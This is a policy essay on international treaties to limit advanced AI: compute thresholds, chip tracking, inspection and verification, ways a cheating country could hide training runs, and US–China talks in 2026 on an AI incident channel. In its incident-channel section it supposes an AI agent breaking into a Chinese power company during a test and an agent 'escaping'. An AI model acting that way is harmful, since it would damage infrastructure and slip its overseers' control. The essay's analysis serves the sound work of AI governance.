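Suppose each method of searching for a hidden project has a 10% chance of finding it in any month, independently of the others, and that a response takes three months. The table gives the chance of finding the project in time to respond.

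| Time the cheater needs | Time left to find the project | One method | Three methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3 months | 27% | 61% |
| 12 months | 9 months | 61% | 94% |
| 24 months | 21 months | 89% | Over 99% |

In this example, making the cheater take 12 months instead of 6 helps as much as adding two detection methods. This is a good reason to set the limit well below the point where AI becomes dangerous.

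It is easier to respond to a violation by a small country. The United States and China could refuse to sell the country chips, impose sanctions and, if necessary, sabotage its project. They could threaten each other with little except a new race or an attack on data centres, so an agreement between them would last only while both preferred mutual restraint. Baruch's critics made much the same point about the veto.

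An agreement also has to offer something to the country that is behind. If countries stopped training new models tomorrow, American companies would still have the best ones, and China would be agreeing to stay second. The United States could offer access to its models or let China reach the same level before the freeze began. It could also sell China advanced chips for data centres that inspectors could monitor. American officials have shown no interest in such a trade. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, called advanced chips the "crown jewels of American technology" in September 2026 and said they were not part of that month's talks, according to ABP Live's *Trump Hails ‘Very Productive’ Talks With Xi Jinping, Says ‘Tremendous Things’ Ahead*.

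### Counting the chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a detailed draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation that has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, so nobody could train another model on that scale. People could keep using existing models.

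AI chips are expensive and specialised, and the supply chain depends on only a few companies. Governments would trace existing chips through sales records, electricity use, spies and whistleblowers, and would track new ones from the factory. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored building. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests security cameras, infrared images from satellites or aircraft, and checks of data centre designs for hidden rooms. The International Atomic Energy Agency already checks the designs of nuclear plants.

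Inspectors would then have to find out what the chips were doing. They could learn a lot from the traffic between chips, because training a large model usually requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly, while answering a user's question takes far fewer. The distinction is less clear with newer training methods, in which a model spends much of its time generating practice answers, a process similar to answering users.

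Inspections would pose a milder form of the problem Baruch faced. An inspector who could examine every chip might learn how a company's best model worked or what an army was using it for. Scher and colleagues accept that verification could leak sensitive information. They want chips to carry tamper-resistant devices that could confirm how the chips were being used with fewer inspections. A device that revealed only whether a chip was training a large model would expose much less than an on-site inspection. But such devices are at an early stage, so inspectors would need physical access at first.

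China's efforts to make its own chips could also complicate the count. In November 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s as they tried to build a domestic industry, which he thought was "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He may be right, but Groves was similarly confident that the Soviet Union lacked good uranium and could not make up for it quickly. A treaty that counted only Western chips would miss more of China's computing power each year, so inspectors would need to enter Chinese chip factories too.

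### Better algorithms and hidden sites

Even a complete count of chips would become less useful over time. If algorithmic efficiency keeps tripling each year, in about 15 months a developer could train a model as capable as R1 while staying within the treaty's limit.

The exemption for small groups of chips would become dangerous too. An H100 can do roughly 10^15 useful operations a second under good conditions, so 16 of them would take about two years to reach 10^24. If the computing power required fell threefold each year, then after four years the same 16 chips could train an equally capable model in about nine days. Ordinary home computers would eventually be powerful enough to do this, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could or should monitor them. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate they cite, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the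 required computing power about sevenfold, equal to nearly two years of average progress.

Arms control had a similar problem in 1972. The first SALT agreement on offensive weapons capped missile launchers, which satellites could count, but not the warheads on each missile. The United States and the Soviet Union put more warheads on their missiles, and their arsenals kept growing.

For this reason, Scher and colleagues would also ban research that makes general AI more capable. Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research. Governments could interview them and encourage whistleblowers, and inspectors could check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. Research on narrow systems, such as self-driving cars, could continue.

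A research ban would be much harder to verify than a count of chips, particularly in China. An American who exposed a secret government project might get help from a newspaper or a senator. A Chinese researcher who did the same could expect a long prison sentence, so Washington could not infer much from the absence of Chinese whistleblowers. If AI systems did most of the research, fewer people would know about a secret project in either country.

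Hidden sites are easier to find if the limit is high. A cheater would need about 390 H100s to perform 10^24 operations in a month. These would fit in one large room and draw about half a megawatt with cooling, so a satellite could easily miss them. MacAskill's draft treaty sets its limit at 10^27, and a run of that size would take about 390,000 H100s and more than 500 megawatts, about half the output of a large nuclear reactor. A low limit gives other countries more time before AI becomes dangerous, but the sites they have to look for are smaller. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that a cheater who spread the work over very many places would probably need many accomplices, any of whom might reveal it.

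Scher and colleagues admit that leaving the world's chips in place would give other countries less warning if one broke the agreement. A country that expelled the inspectors could start a forbidden training run almost at once, whereas it might need a decade or more if governments had dismantled the chips and the factories that make them. But dismantling them would take away the AI that hospitals and companies already use, and governments would be even less likely to sign. Scher and colleagues also warn that delaying an agreement would make it harder to verify. They think large secret government data centres probably did not exist in 2025, but that governments might build them as they came to see how superintelligence could increase their power.

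### A halt or a slower pace

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, is much simpler than a treaty. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could do it safely and controllably. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, signed it. Roussel and colleagues cite polls in which 64% of Americans thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable.

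The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, objected that a ban by one country would give China an enormous advantage, and pointed to Alibaba's new roadmap to superintelligence. This is a good objection to a ban by the United States alone, but not to an agreement that also bound Alibaba. The statement's main weakness is that it doesn't specify who would judge the scientific consensus or how one country could check on another.

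MIRI's draft treaty answers the second question in detail, and assumes that partial bans don't last. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but left everyone else free to continue, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. The treaty therefore aims to cover every country, by persuasion if possible and by sanctions if not. It might last for decades, until researchers had a record of solving the relevant safety problems.

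At first, only the United States and China would sit on the council that governed the treaty. The treaty could prevent a one-country outcome, but it would put two countries in charge of everyone else's AI. Kenyans, for example, would be safer from a reckless race but would have no vote on what they were allowed to build. Scher and colleagues also concede that governments could misuse the monitoring against their own people, but they argue that the present course is worse because between one and ten people might end up controlling superintelligence. Their argument is persuasive if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon. People who think it is far away would have to accept surveillance and give up useful technology to prevent a danger they consider remote.

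Amodei's September 2026 essay proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Companies can take the first step without a treaty. Anthropic promised to do so on its own, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match it. Coordinating their pace would be legally riskier, because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back products. Amodei also thinks democracies can slow down only as much as their lead over China allows, so a long slowdown would still require an agreement with China.

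Countries without a leading laboratory could also try to impose limits. AI chips depend on Dutch machines, South Korean memory and Japanese chemicals. The three countries could refuse to supply chipmakers whose customers, American or not, exceeded an agreed limit. However, Japan and South Korea rely on the United States for their defence, and the Dutch and Japanese governments have so far restricted exports to China in line with American policy. American and Chinese companies could also keep using the chips they already have. The three countries might have more success with a modest demand, such as a right to inspect the largest training runs.

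### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

When Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, neither wanted to slow AI down. Trump wrote beforehand that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. Xi put more emphasis on keeping AI under human control. Business Today's *Trump Xi meet* contrasts this public concern for oversight with Washington's focus on its lead, though China was also trying to move quickly.

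The United States and China agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House promised another exchange by November. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) interprets this as the presidents' next meeting, in Shenzhen. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry confirmed both the dialogue and the channel. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

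The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Suppose an American company's AI agent breaks into a Chinese power company during a test. Chinese officials might mistake this for an attack by the American government and retaliate. A quick message explaining what happened, with technical evidence, might stop them. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that the two countries would probably concentrate on incidents that caused serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, thought an incident involving nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

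But a government can report only what it knows. OpenAI took 83 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, and a hotline between Washington and Beijing would not have made the company act sooner. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, told VOA that both countries would first need to make their main AI companies report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on and appoint technical staff to pass them on. Greer raised the more basic problem that most governments have no AI department to call.

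A government might also use the channel to lie. For example, China could attack an American network with AI and claim that an agent had escaped. American officials would need evidence they could check, but China might not want to reveal how its systems worked. This is the same trade-off between transparency and security, though the two governments would have to share evidence about only one incident at a time.

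Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific countries. Three days earlier, Washington had announced its new restrictions on renting chips, and Beijing had threatened countermeasures. The Daily Jagran reports that Trump told the summit the United States would not allow anything to "control or stifle" AI, though he also said its "bad elements" needed very careful management. In its account of the bilateral meeting, China called for more coordination on safety risks and human control but did not mention the chip restrictions. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* says the two sides had agreed in principle to explore the incident channel, but its scope and operation were still unclear, which is less than the White House had announced in September.

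Bessent said after the trip that the presidents had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. At one point he spoke of "any military decisions", and at another of major military operations. A drone that picks its own target makes a military decision but doesn't launch a major operation, so only the first description would cover it. Joe Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons, so the new understanding would go further under either description. But neither government could easily check whether the other kept to it, and an officer who approved each of a computer's recommendations within five seconds would still count as involved.

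These steps could make an accidental war less likely, and even a vague understanding gives officers in both countries a reason to object to fully automatic weapons. But the steps don't limit how much computing power either country uses, how capable its models become or how large a lead it may gain, so each country could keep every promise it made in 2026 and still try to reach superintelligence first. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former US official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could support. In his view, China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation.

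### The United Nations and Shanghai

In 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres supported the idea of an AI organisation similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up two much weaker bodies, a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel assesses evidence about AI's risks and benefits without recommending policies, and both bodies exclude military uses. Neither has inspectors or the authority to order anyone to stop a training run.

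A trusted scientific panel could still help a later treaty work. The October 2025 statement calls for a ban that would end only when scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence was safe, and a panel could determine whether they did. Its findings would be more credible if its members came from many countries than if Washington or Beijing had chosen them. The panel could also tell governments how quickly algorithms were improving, so they would know when to lower a limit on computing power. The dialogue lets countries like Malawi state their views, but it doesn't give them the power to make the United States or China act on what they say.

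WAICO, China's new organisation in Shanghai, could help its members use AI, but restricting the most dangerous forms of AI is a separate task. WAICO would need quite different powers to inspect Chinese or American laboratories. A country might reasonably join for the training courses and look elsewhere for protection from a Chinese or American monopoly.

### Could small steps lead to real limits?

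In *Artificial General Intelligence*, a white paper from a 2018 meeting, Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues recommended that countries first cooperate on concrete, low-stakes issues. This would create precedents and working relationships for harder agreements later. The incident channel fits that advice. Scher and colleagues also propose building up to their treaty in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures.

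The Cold War offers some support for this approach. In June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline. That August, they and Britain banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. Neither measure stopped the arms race, and the world's stock of nuclear warheads had more than doubled by 1986. So a hotline can come before a limit, but the first limits may apply only to things that are easy to observe, while the competition continues in everything else.

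For AI, a comparable next step might be advance notice of the largest training runs, since satellites can already see most of the data centres big enough for such runs. Notice would reveal few secrets and give officials some practice in checking each other's claims. But it might also let each country know how close its rival was, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model that knowledge made developers less careful. Giving notice would therefore be safer if it came with some commitment to hold back.

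Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that the leaders' meetings should be judged partly by whether officials turned the leaders' agreements into working arrangements. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They will probably have to discuss soybeans, finish an agreement on tariff cuts and decide what happens to their trade truce, which expires on 10 January. That would leave them less time for the incident channel.
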